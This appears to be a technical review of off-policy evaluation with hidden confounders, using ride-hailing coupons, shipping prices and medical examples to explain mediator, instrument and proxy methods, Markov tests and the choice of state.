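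## A ride-hailing platform: recovery through mediators, instruments and proxies

When hidden conditions affect both a decision and what follows it, we generally can't recover a new policy's value from ordinary records, but extra recorded variables sometimes make this possible. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies a ride-hailing company. When a customer opens the app and enters a destination, the platform decides whether to offer a 20% coupon. An automated policy makes these decisions, but staff intervene when a thunderstorm or a concert leaves an area with far more passengers than drivers. The database doesn't record these events.

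Let A_t be the coupon decision, U_t the hidden conditions and S_t the recorded state, which includes the trip's length and the local balance of drivers and requests. The path A_t ← U_t → R_{t+1} contains no recorded variable, so no choice of state satisfies the back-door condition.

### Hidden causes without memory

Shi and colleagues first reduce the problem from many decisions to one by assuming *memoryless unmeasured confounding*, a term they credit to Kallus and Zhou. U_t takes a fresh value each period from a distribution that depends only on the current state S_t, as in Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method. The other variables of period t don't depend directly on earlier periods either.

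The recorded process is then an MDP. As the inventory example showed, this doesn't make the logged transition probabilities valid for a new policy. But it does mean that the analyst lacks only one thing, the response to a decision within a single period. Write P(s', r | do(a), s) for the probability of the next state and reward when someone sets the decision to a in state s. The value of starting in state s then satisfies

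V(s) = Σ_a g(a | s) Σ_{s', r} P(s', r | do(a), s) [r + γV(s')].

This works because the hidden conditions have the same distribution in state s however the customer got there.

In this application, a period is an occasion when a customer opens the app. The same customer's periods may be days apart, which makes the assumption more plausible, but it fails for a customer who opens the app twice during one storm.

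A weaker, higher-order version lets U_t also depend on what the company recorded in the previous K − 1 periods. The analyst then adds those records to the state and proceeds as before. If U_t depends directly on earlier hidden causes, and no such window of records accounts for that dependence, the recorded process is a POMDP and the equation for V(s) no longer holds. The mediator method below can still handle the hidden causes, but the analyst must then condition on the whole recorded history.

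Nobody can test memorylessness directly. As with Bruns-Smith and Zhou's bounds, the analyst can test the Markov property and, if it fails, add past periods to the state. If the property still fails after the analyst has added many periods, Shi and colleagues suggest methods for POMDPs.

### A mediator: the final discount

A *mediator* is a variable through which a decision has its effect. Here it is the final discount M_t that the customer sees. This can differ from the coupon because the platform also runs other promotions. Two groups of edges must be absent from the graph:

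- **No direct effect of the coupon.** A_t has no arrow to R_{t+1} or S_{t+1}, so it affects them only through M_t.
- **No hidden influence on the discount.** Given the state, no hidden cause affects both the coupon and the discount, or both the discount and what follows.

Under these conditions, setting the coupon decision to a gives

P(s', r | do(a), s) = Σ_u P(u | s) Σ_m P(m | a, s) P(s', r | m, s, u).

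The analyst can't compute this sum without U. But consider the logged customers who had coupon decision a' and discount m. Once we know the state and the coupon decision, the discount tells us nothing more about U, so

P(s', r | m, a', s) = Σ_u P(u | a', s) P(s', r | m, s, u).

Averaging this over the logged decisions, with weights P(a' | s), turns P(u | a', s) back into P(u | s). The result contains only recorded variables:

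P(s', r | do(a), s) = Σ_m P(m | a, s) Σ_{a'} P(s', r | m, a', s) P(a' | s).

This is the standard front-door formula, applied within each period. As in the early-bookings example, a is the policy's decision and a' ranges over the logged decisions.

Suppose half of all requests come during storms. The platform gives coupons to 90% of customers in calm weather and 10% in storms. The final discount is high for 80% of customers with a coupon and 20% of those without. In calm weather, 20% of requests become rides at the low discount and 40% at the high one. In storms the figures are 70% and 90%. The logs then look like this:

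| Coupon | Final discount | Requests that became rides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 45% |
| Yes | Low | 25% |
| No | High | 85% |
| No | Low | 65% |

Overall, 41% of requests with a coupon became rides, against 69% of those without, so coupons seem to put customers off. Half of all customers received a coupon, so the inner sum is (45% + 85%)/2 = 65% for a high discount and 45% for a low one. The formula then correctly gives 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 45% = 61% for always offering the coupon and 49% for never offering it.

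The formula also works only if the final discount sometimes differs from the coupon. Otherwise, the two middle rows of the table would be empty and the inner sum would be undefined. The other promotions fill those rows.

An equivalent method multiplies each logged reward by

Σ_a g(a | s) P(m | a, s) / P(m | a', s),

where a' is the logged decision. To evaluate "always offer the coupon", customers with a coupon get a weight of 1. Those without one get a weight of 4 if their discount was high and 0.25 if it was low. Unlike ordinary inverse propensity weighting, this uses customers whose logged decision differs from the policy's.

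Adding the discount to the state does not remove the bias, because the discount comes after the decision. When Shi and colleagues tried this in simulations with three standard methods, all three remained badly biased.

### One week of coupons

The company's data cover all ride requests in one city from 16 to 22 September. The reward is the price after the discount if the customer takes the ride, and zero otherwise. Shi and colleagues compare two policies. One offers every customer a coupon with probability 0.5. The other offers coupons to 70% of customers in areas with far more vacant drivers than requests, and to 30% elsewhere.

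They estimate that the targeted policy is worth 0.63 more than the random one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.23. Double reinforcement learning, a method that assumes no hidden causes, gives −0.96 for the same difference, with an interval from −2.07 to 0.14.

Shi and colleagues had expected the targeted policy to perform better and regard the first result as more credible. But nobody ran the two policies, so the true difference is unknown. The intervals overlap slightly, and the second includes zero, so the standard method doesn't establish that the random policy is better. In a simulation built from the same data, where the true difference was 0.17, the mediator method's intervals contained that value about as often as they should. This is evidence that the estimator works, but not that the assumptions about the real platform hold.

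Those assumptions are open to question. Customers see the final discount but not which promotion produced it, which is a good reason to think the coupon has no separate effect. The second assumption is harder to defend, because staff who withdraw coupons during a storm might cut other promotions too, and the storm would then affect the discount directly.

We cannot use the logs to test whether the required edges are missing, because a model without those edges can reproduce any distribution of coupons, discounts and outcomes within a period. In one such model, the hidden condition is identical to the coupon decision and determines it, the discount depends on the coupon, and customers react to both the discount and the hidden condition. We can check in the logs whether the discount varies enough, but we can justify the missing edges only if we know how the platform sets promotions.

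Shi and colleagues suggest a similar use in medicine. A patient's attitude may affect both the choice of treatment and recovery, while age, weight and clinical condition determine the dose. The dose could then serve as the mediator, provided the state includes these three variables, because they also affect recovery. If the treatment also affected recovery by other routes, the analyst could recover only the part of its effect that passes through the dose.

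### An instrument: a suggestion that staff may ignore

An *instrument* is a recorded variable Z_t that shifts the decision and affects the outcome only through that decision. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, study a short-video platform that bids against other companies to show consumers ads for its own app. A_t records whether a consumer sees the company's ad, and the reward is a download. The data omit both rival bids and the ad that appears if the company loses the auction. The instrument is whether the company bids.

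Given the state, an instrument must be independent of the hidden cause, change the probability of the decision, and affect the reward and the next state only through the decision.

These conditions do not identify a policy's value. Suppose the ride-hailing software suggests a coupon for a random half of customers. Staff follow the suggestion in calm weather and never offer coupons in storms. With the same ride rates as before, but with the coupon itself now acting as the discount, the logs are:

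| Suggestion | Customers who get a coupon | Rides among those with a coupon | Rides among those without | Rides overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a coupon | 50% | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Don't offer one | 0% | none to observe | 45% | 45% |

Nobody ever received a coupon in a storm, so the logs would be the same whether coupons raised the share of storm requests that become rides from 70% to 90% or had no effect in storms. Always offering coupons would turn 65% of all requests into rides in the first case and 55% in the second.

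The instrument still narrows the range of values this policy could have. Without it, the logs are consistent with any value from 10% to 85%. If we look only at customers for whom the software suggested a coupon, the range is 20% to 70%.

To get a single number, Xu and colleagues assume *no additive interaction*, which means that the decision changes the expected outcome by the same amount whatever the hidden condition. Let p_z(s) be the probability of A = 1 in state s when the instrument is z. Then

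P_g(s', r | s) = Σ_z c(z | s) P(s', r | z, s),

with c(1 | s) = [g(1 | s) − p_0(s)] / [p_1(s) − p_0(s)] and c(0 | s) = 1 − c(1 | s).

In the example, c(1) = 2 and c(0) = −1 for the policy of always offering coupons, so the value is 2 × 55% − 45% = 65%. Rides rise from 45% to 55% when the share of customers with coupons rises from 0 to 50%, and the formula extrapolates linearly to 65% when everyone gets one. This is right if and only if coupons work as well in storms as at other times.

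Xu and colleagues state the assumption for the average reward and the average next state. For the next state, the average is enough only in special cases, such as when the state can take only two values. In general, the decision must shift the whole distribution of the next state equally under every hidden condition, because later rewards may depend on more than the average. The assumption is also strong in their application, because the hidden cause includes the ad that appears when the company loses the auction. The company's ad would have to gain the same number of downloads whether it displaced a direct competitor or an unrelated product.

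Fu and colleagues instead assume *independent compliance*. The instrument must change the probability of the decision by the same amount under every hidden condition, but the decision's effects may differ. With two decisions and a matching two-valued instrument, their equation is

V(s) = E[w_t (R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1})) | S_t = s],

where w_t = ± g(A_t | S_t) / [Δ(S_t, A_t) P(Z_t | S_t)].

The sign is positive when the decision matches the instrument and negative when it doesn't. Δ(s, a) is the amount by which an instrument value of a raises the probability of decision a.

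The staff above violate this assumption because they always comply in calm weather and never in storms. Suppose instead that a suggestion raises the share of customers with coupons from 40% to 80% in calm weather and from 10% to 50% in storms. A coupon raises the share who ride from 20% to 50% in calm weather and from 70% to 80% in storms. Across all customers, a suggestion then raises the share with a coupon from 25% to 65%, and the share with both a coupon and a ride from 14% to 40%. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 26/40 = 65%, the correct value of always offering a coupon. This works because the suggestion adds coupons equally in both kinds of weather, so the extra coupons reach a representative group. Xu and colleagues' formula would give 66.5%, because coupons now increase rides more in calm weather than in storms.

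Both papers also assume memorylessness to extend the result over many periods. Fu and colleagues show that multiplying the weights across periods avoids that assumption, but the resulting formula requires records as long as the horizon, and the products of weights grow quickly.

We can check directly in the logs whether the instrument shifts the decision. If the software draws suggestions at random, they are independent of the hidden cause by design. That independence is not guaranteed when a company bids more because it expects weak competition.

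Logs can occasionally disprove the assumption that the instrument acts only through the decision. For two-valued variables, one test adds two shares: the share of customers with a suggestion who got a coupon and took a ride, and the share of customers without a suggestion who got a coupon but took no ride. If the instrument is valid, the total cannot exceed 1, because each customer would either take a ride when given a coupon or not. Passing the test does little to show that the instrument is valid. The extra assumption about compliance or interaction concerns hidden conditions, so it must come from knowledge of how staff or customers behave.

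### Proxies: two noisy measurements of a storm

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden cause imperfectly. Suppose the platform has two signs of a storm, drivers' reports of rain (D) and delays at the local airport (F). They must meet these conditions, given the state:

- Airport delays depend on the storm but not on the coupon or the drivers' reports.
- Drivers' reports may influence the coupon, but they tell us nothing about rides once we know the storm and the coupon decision.

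Let half of all requests come during storms. The platform gives coupons to 80% of customers in calm weather and 20% in storms. With a coupon, 40% of requests become rides in calm weather and 90% in storms, so always offering coupons is worth 65%. Drivers report rain in 60% of storms and 10% of calm periods. The airport has delays in 75% of storms and 25% of calm periods. Among customers with a coupon, the logs show:

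| Drivers report rain | Airport delays | Requests that became rides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55% | 70% |
| No | 30% | 45% |

The raw average for customers with a coupon is 50%. Adjusting for both proxies as ordinary covariates gives about 56%, because weather still varies among customers with the same proxy readings.

A better method mixes the two rows so that airport delays are as common as they are among all customers (50%). This requires weights of 0.8 and 0.2, since 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%. The same weights give 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%, the correct value. Storms make up 60% of the first row and 10% of the second, so the mixture contains 50% storms, even though nobody recorded them. Matching the delays ensures this because delays depend only on whether there is a storm.

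In matrix form, the calculation is

E[R | do(a)] = E[R | D, a] × P(F | D, a)^{-1} × P(F),

where D and F run over all their values. Multiplying the first two factors gives a *bridge function* h(f, a), which solves

E[R | D = d, A = a] = Σ_f h(f, a) P(f | d, a) for every d.

The value of setting the decision to a is then Σ_f h(f, a) P(f). In the example, h is 1.15 with airport delays and 0.15 without, and its average is again 65%. Like the function b in the hidden-demand example, h compensates for measurement errors, so it can exceed 1 even though the reward can't.

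The matrix must be invertible. If drivers reported rain equally often in all weather, the two rows would be identical and every mixture would give the same share of delays. For continuous variables, the corresponding requirement is *completeness*. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, it has the same form as the condition on past observations in the hidden-demand example, with the first proxy replacing those observations.

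Analysts can check from the logs whether the recorded matrix is invertible, but not how many values the hidden cause has. If it has three values, such as calm weather, storms and concerts, two-valued proxies are too coarse even when their matrix is invertible. Judging whether the independence conditions hold also requires knowledge of the setting. For instance, the number of customers waiting for a car would be a poor replacement for airport delays, because coupons would increase it.

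### Past observations as proxies

Tennenholtz, Shalit and Mannor extended the matrix method to sequences of decisions in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*. Uehara and colleagues explain that this method covers problems with finitely many states, and that later work used bridge functions to allow more flexible models. In this approach, neighbouring observations in the same record can serve as the two proxies.

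Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, adapt the method to learning a model for planning. They consider a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty, that affects treatment, health and reward. The previous recorded state X_{k-1} takes the place of the drivers' reports, and the current one, X_k, takes the place of the airport delays. For each period they compute a weight matrix

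W_k = P(X_k | X_{k-1}, a_k)^{-1} P(X_k, x_{k-1} | X_{k-2}, a_{k-1}),

where capital letters stand for all values of a variable and small letters for one value. Multiplying these matrices carries the correction forward, much as the weights 0.8 and 0.2 did for one decision. A final factor, P(r_t, x_t | X_{t-1}, a_t), supplies the reward. Weighting by the policy's probabilities and summing over recorded histories gives the distribution of the reward under the policy.

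Past observations can serve as proxies only if the hidden context persists. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that invertibility fails if the context takes an independent value each period, because earlier observations then carry no information about it. Memoryless confounding therefore rules out past observations as proxies, even though it simplifies the mediator and instrument methods. Two measurements from the same period, such as the rain reports and airport delays, can still work.

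Their invertibility condition has a more basic problem. The full hidden state combines the recorded state with the context, so it has more possible values than the recorded state alone. Their simulated intensive care unit has four levels of illness and two risk profiles, which makes eight hidden states but only four possible observations. One of the matrices they assume to be invertible would therefore be eight by four, and a matrix that isn't square has no inverse. The theorem doesn't cover their example, and richer proxies would be necessary.

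Their planning model also corrects only the reward. It takes the next-state probabilities from the logs, so they still reflect the doctors' private knowledge of the patient's risk. In the simulation, the resulting policy earned about 1.4% more than one learned without any correction, but this gain doesn't show that the method recovers the value of a policy.

### Combining records from two cities

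Sometimes no single set of records is enough. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines records from several populations to evaluate decisions in another.

Suppose the company wants to offer coupons in a new city. Customers there respond to discounts as customers did in the earlier mediator example, where 65% of requests become rides at a high discount and 45% at a low one. Promotions there work as they do in a second city, where 60% of customers with a coupon and 10% of those without end up with a high discount. If the company always offered coupons in the new city, 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 45% = 57% of requests would become rides, compared with 47% if it never offered them. Neither of the other cities' records could supply both the response to discounts and the effect of coupons on discounts.

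This calculation requires the effect of the discount on rides and the effect of the coupon on the discount, not just correlations. The paper allows hidden causes to distort both relationships, and also allows the coupon to affect rides directly. It uses two additional variables, Z_1 and Z_2, as instruments in the first city and proxies in the second. For one decision, the equations are

E_1[h_1(M, A, S) − R | Z_1, Z_2] = 0

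E_2[h_2(Z_2, A, S) − h_1(M, A, S) | Z_1, A, S] = 0,

where E_1 and E_2 are averages in the two cities. The first equation recovers the response to the discount and the coupon. The second corrects for hidden causes of the coupon and the discount. The expected reward of setting the decision to a in the new city is then E_2[h_2(Z_2, a, S) | S = s].

Besides completeness, the first equation requires the reward to equal a fixed function of the discount, coupon and state plus an error unrelated to the instruments. This second requirement serves the same purpose as the extra assumptions about compliance or interaction. The paper extends the approach to sequences of decisions and gives a learning algorithm for problems whose random variation is normally distributed.

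The cities may differ in how they assign coupons, since the new policy replaces that process. But the response to discounts must be the same in the first city as in the new city, and the second city must turn coupons into discounts the same way the new city does. If the company has never offered coupons in the new city, it cannot confirm either similarity from the other two cities' records.

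## A simulated shipping market: the cost of a wrong state and ways to choose one

An invalid state can lead to a wrong estimate of a policy's value. A company choosing a pricing policy from its logs will mainly want to know how much money this mistake costs, which Andersen and Zhao measured in a simulated shipping market more realistic than their small examples.

Each ship in the simulation takes six containers. Staff publish an initial price two weeks before departure, see the first week's bookings and then set an updated price for the last week. So every week they set two prices, an initial one for a new ship and an updated one for the ship before it. Each price can be 1, 2 or 3.

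Demand for a ship is either strong or weak, and nobody observes it directly. With the listed parameters, the company's estimate of demand is right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring random noise and the capacity limit, first-week bookings average 2.3 at price 1 and 1.5 at price 2 when demand is strong, and 1.4 and 0.2 when it is weak. The company therefore earns more at price 2 when demand is strong and at price 1 when it is weak.

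Staff raise the initial price if the estimate is high or if the previous ship sold well at a high initial price. They also pick 15% of prices at random, which ensures positivity.

The state contains four variables: last week's initial price, the bookings it brought, and the demand estimates for the two ships. In the basic market, where demand is independent from one ship to the next, this state meets all three of Andersen and Zhao's conditions. The older estimate has to be in it because of this path:

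earlier initial price → last week's initial price ← older estimate ← demand → second-week bookings.

Last week's initial price is a collider here, and having it in the state opens the path. The older estimate blocks it again.

### Four versions of the market

Andersen and Zhao changed the basic market in three ways:

- Demand carries over from the previous ship with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9.
- Customers compare the updated price with the previous week's updated price, and staff take that earlier price into account too. A favourable comparison multiplies average second-week bookings by about 2.7, 7.4 or 55, up to the ship's capacity. (The text treats a price cut as favourable, but the printed formula rewards a price rise. Either way, the earlier price matters.)
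- Staff sometimes learn a rival's price and set their initial price one level below it. Undercutting the rival multiplies average first-week bookings by about 2.7, 20 or 148, again up to capacity.

For each market, Andersen and Zhao generated 100,000 episodes of 500 weeks and used policy iteration to learn a pricing policy. The table gives average revenue over 500 weeks, with the gain over the logging policy in brackets. They call these gains "regret", which usually means a shortfall, but here positive figures are improvements.

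| Market | Strength | Logging policy | Four-variable state | Valid state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | – | 1,969 | 2,056 (+4.4%) | 2,055 (+4.4%) |
| Persistent demand | 0.1 | 1,971 | 2,058 (+4.4%) | none short of full history |
| | 0.5 | 1,978 | 2,063 (+4.3%) | |
| | 0.9 | 1,986 | 1,987 (+0.05%) | |
| Customers compare prices | 1 | 2,227 | 2,020 (−9.3%) | 2,451 (+10.1%) |
| | 2 | 2,402 | 2,041 (−15.0%) | 3,019 (+25.7%) |
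| | 4 | 2,415 | 2,042 (−15.5%) | 3,911 (+62.0%) |
| Hidden competitor prices | 1 | 2,390 | 2,621 (+9.7%) | none |
| | 3 | 3,002 | 2,934 (−2.3%) | |
| | 5 | 3,221 | 3,112 (−3.4%) | |

In the market where customers compare prices, the four-variable state omits last week's updated price, which affects both the new updated price and the bookings. This omission violates the dynamic back-door condition. It also violates memorylessness, because an earlier decision outside the state directly affects new bookings. Adding that price to the state turns a loss of 15.5% into a gain of 62%.

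With the four-variable state, revenue also stays between 2,020 and 2,042, slightly below its level in the basic market, however strongly customers react. A policy without access to the last updated price can improve on that price only by chance, so it seems to win almost none of the extra bookings, while staff, who remember the price, win some.

In the other two altered markets, policies learned with an invalid state sometimes still outperformed staff. Persistent demand violates memorylessness at every strength, but the gain hardly changes until demand persists 90% of the time. Competitor prices also confound the logs at every strength, and at the weakest setting the learned policy still beat staff by 9.7%. A graph shows whether a state is valid, but not how much an invalid state will reduce the gain, because its edges have no numbers.

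### What one simulator leaves open

The table compares what the learned policies earned, not what the algorithm predicted they would earn, so it doesn't measure the error in off-policy evaluation. Predicted and actual earnings can differ a lot even when the algorithm picks the best policy, because it may overvalue every policy by the same amount.

The losses in the competitor-price market also have two possible causes. Confounding in the logs may have led the algorithm to a worse policy, and the learned policy lacks information that staff have. Rivals' prices are equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, so a policy that doesn't observe them undercuts the rival two thirds of the time if it charges 1 and one third of the time if it charges 2. Staff who know the rival's price can undercut it whenever it is above 1, without charging less than they need to. Even the best policy based on the recorded variables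 might therefore earn less than staff do. Andersen and Zhao don't report what that policy would earn, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4% loss comes from confounding.

In this market too, raising the "strength" from its weakest setting to its strongest both makes undercutting more profitable and increases the share of non-random initial prices that staff base on the rival's price, from 50% to 90%.

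The simulated logs cover 50 million weeks per market, or almost a million years, and the four-variable state has only 84 possible values, so sampling error is tiny. A real company with ten years of records would also have to consider whether a larger state leaves too few records for each value. The percentages depend on invented parameters and on how good the staff's own rule is, so they are not forecasts for any real market.

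### Testing whether a state forgets too much

Andersen and Zhao knew which state was right because they had written the simulator. They leave algorithms for choosing a state from real data to future work, but other researchers have developed methods for parts of the task.

One part of choosing a state is testing whether it has the Markov property, meaning that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and decision. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops a test for logged data. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and decision, and a backward model uses the same information to reconstruct the previous state and decision. If the Markov property holds, the forward model's errors are uncorrelated with anything in the past.

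Write X_t for the state and decision at time t. For any functions f and h and any gap q ≥ 0, the Markov property then implies

E[ {f(S_{t+q+1}) − E[f(S_{t+q+1}) | X_{t+q}]} × {h(X_{t−1}) − E[h(X_{t−1}) | X_t]} ] = 0.

Shi, Wan and colleagues use waves with randomly chosen frequencies for f and h, because averages of such waves describe a whole distribution and not just its mean. They compute the product for 100 random pairs of waves and several gaps, take the largest result and compare it with a threshold they obtain by simulation.

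The average product is still zero if one model is wrong, as long as the other is right. This protection is useful because the test fits both models with machine learning, here random forests, which make errors in finite samples. The backward model offers it only if the logging policy used nothing but the current state. If staff also used earlier information, the test relies on the forward model alone.

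Unlike Andersen and Zhao's memorylessness condition, the test conditions on the current decision, so in the basic pricing example the test would accept a state that omits last week's price. If customers remember that price, the test would reject that state given enough data.

To choose how much history to include, Shi, Wan and colleagues start with the latest observation and add one earlier period at a time until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects it after they have added many periods, they conclude that the process has a hidden state.

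They applied this search to records of six people with type 1 diabetes, covering about eight weeks each. The variables were hourly blood sugar, carbohydrates and exercise, and the decision was the insulin dose. The p-values for one to four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so the search stopped at four hours, the first length with a p-value above their 1% threshold. Policies learned with four hours of history had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. But eight hours came close at −54.9, and all these values are off-policy estimates from only six patients.

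Failing to reject a state is weak evidence that it is good enough. Shi, Wan and colleagues also tried the test on a puzzle in which a tiger stays behind one of two doors and a listener hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. No finite window of past sounds is Markov, because every sound helps to locate the tiger. With 50 to 200 records and a 10% threshold, the test rejected well over half the time in almost all cases, but less often for longer windows. The search reaches the right conclusion only if the test rejects at every length, so with little data it can easily stop too soon.

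### Why no such test exists for confounding

A test calculated from the logs can distinguish two models only if they produce different logs. The two models in the competitor-price example, one confounded and one not, produce the same logs, so any test would reject both equally often, however much data it used.

Logs can also pass a Markov test and still be confounded, as in the inventory example. When Shi, Zhu and colleagues simulated such a process, the bias of double reinforcement learning did not shrink as they added records, while the error of their mediator method fell towards zero.

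Failing a Markov test doesn't prove confounding either, since hidden demand that staff know nothing about also makes a short state fail.

To test for confounding, an analyst needs something besides the logs and the assumption being tested. A company could randomise its prices for a few weeks and compare the results with what the logs predict. Data on an instrument can also sometimes contradict the assumptions made about it. Otherwise, the analyst has to ask staff what they knew when they set prices.

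### Building the smallest state from a known graph

If the graph is known, an analyst can derive a state from it without searching. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, give a procedure that works backwards from the last decision.

Suppose that each week, before setting a price, a company records customer enquiries E_t, trade news N_t and the weather. Revenue depends on the price and on enquiries. Enquiries depend on the same week's news, on last week's price and on enquiries two weeks earlier, because regular customers ship every second week. News depends on the previous week's news, and the weather affects none of these. The procedure then runs as follows:

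1. In the last week, T, the state needs only the recorded cause of revenue, E_T. News in the same week affects enquiries, so the procedure puts N_T on a side list.
2. In week T−1, the state needs E_{T−1} for that week's revenue. It also needs the earlier causes of everything in the next state or on the side list. These are E_{T−2}, which affects E_T, and N_{T−1}, which affects N_T.
3. In week T−2, the state keeps E_{T−2}, because the next state contains it. The procedure adds E_{T−3} and N_{T−2} for the same reasons as before.

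The pattern repeats at earlier times, so the state is {E_t, E_{t−1}, N_t}, which does not include the weather. A window containing everything recorded in the last two weeks would have six variables instead of three.

Xu, Maasch and Gan call a state valid if it is Markov and leads to the same best decisions as the full window. They prove that their state is minimal, in the sense that removing any variable makes it invalid in some model that fits the graph. The idea is to make the removed variable a fair coin and reward the decision only if it matches, so a learner who can't see the coin succeeds half the time.

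A minimal state need not be unique. If a company records both a demand indicator and its exact opposite, either one will do.

The procedure assumes that the analyst knows the whole graph and that there are no hidden common causes, so it can't be used for the competitor-price or capacity examples. It is designed for online learning, in which the learner makes its own decisions, so an analyst using somebody else's logs must also check the back-door paths into the logged decisions. Because the procedure targets the best policy, it may leave out variables that another policy uses. For example, an analyst evaluating a rule that reacts to the weather would have to add the weather to the state.

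### When the smallest state learns worse

A learner can do worse when irrelevant inputs are removed. Xu, Maasch and Gan tested this with neural networks on randomly generated processes with ten variables per step. They used four settings, combining delays of five or ten steps for some effects with episodes of 25 or 30 steps. In three of the four, networks that received the smallest state earned less reward than networks that received a plain window of recent observations.

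Their explanation is that a variable can be redundant in theory and still help a network estimate values from limited data. They also found that networks with the smallest state fit early data too closely and then predicted later data worse. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish that the missing variables caused the problem.

They then built a method called MOSE, which starts with the whole window and learns which inputs to drop. In these four settings it beat both the smallest state and the plain window. A version that always keeps the smallest state's variables did better still, though some of its advantage may come from extra training, since it also updates its network one extra time on each batch of data. Even so, the results suggest keeping the variables in the smallest state without automatically discarding the rest.

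This finding doesn't justify adding variables without checking them. In these experiments, no extra variable harmed validity, because the processes had no hidden common causes and the learner made its own decisions. In a company's logs, an extra variable might be a collider, like vessel capacity in the earlier example, and could introduce bias that more data would not remove.

### Choosing among valid sets for precision

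Several sets of variables may all give the right answer with unlimited data but differ in how much data they need. In *Efficient adjustment sets in causal graphical models with hidden variables*, Smucler, Sapienza and Rotnitzky (2020) show how to choose among them for a single decision, including when the policy reacts to recorded variables. They compare the large-sample variance of estimators that assume no particular form for the relationships between variables.

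Two rules do most of the work:

- Adding variables that are unrelated to the decision, given the variables already in the set, never increases the variance. It reduces the variance if they help predict the outcome.
- Removing variables that are unrelated to the outcome, given the decision and the rest of the set, never increases the variance. It reduces the variance if they help predict the decision.

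Suppose a company wants to know average bookings at a high price, which staff charge half the time. Bookings average 80 when a trade fair is on and 40 when it isn't, with a remaining variance of 100. Fairs take place in half of all weeks, and staff ignore them. Two employees take turns setting the price. One charges the high price 90% of the time and the other 10%, but customers don't care who set it. Any choice of these two variables is valid, and the variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of weeks, is:

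| Variables adjusted for | Variance × number of weeks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 |
| Trade fair only | 600 |
| Employee only | 2,778 |
| Both | 956 |

Adjusting for the employee alone requires more than four times as much data as adjusting for the fair alone, because the employee predicts the price very well. Within each employee's weeks, one of the two prices is rare, so a few records receive very large weights.

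Smucler and colleagues prove that, if no variables are hidden, one valid set gives estimates at least as precise as those from any other valid set, whatever the distribution of the data. This set starts with the direct causes of the outcome and of every variable between the decision and the outcome on a causal path. It then excludes the decision, the later variables on those paths and anything those variables affect, and adds whatever the policy reacts to. In the example, the set includes the trade fair and excludes the employee.

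With hidden variables, there may be no single best set, because one valid set can give more precise estimates than another under some distributions and less precise estimates under others. A best set still exists if every recorded variable is a direct or indirect cause of the decision, the outcome or something the policy uses. Even without that condition, if the records contain at least one valid set, there is a most precise one among the valid sets from which nothing can be removed without making them invalid. Smucler and colleagues give fast algorithms for finding it.

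These rules do not carry over directly to sequences of decisions. A variable that does not affect this week's revenue may help predict next week's state, and dropping it could violate memorylessness. How much the analyst can drop also depends on what the state will be used for. Zhou's *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* studies processes in which some variables never affect the reward. Estimating how the full state evolves can require all the variables, but the best policy depends only on those that matter for the reward. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) proposes ways to compress a state before estimating a policy's value.
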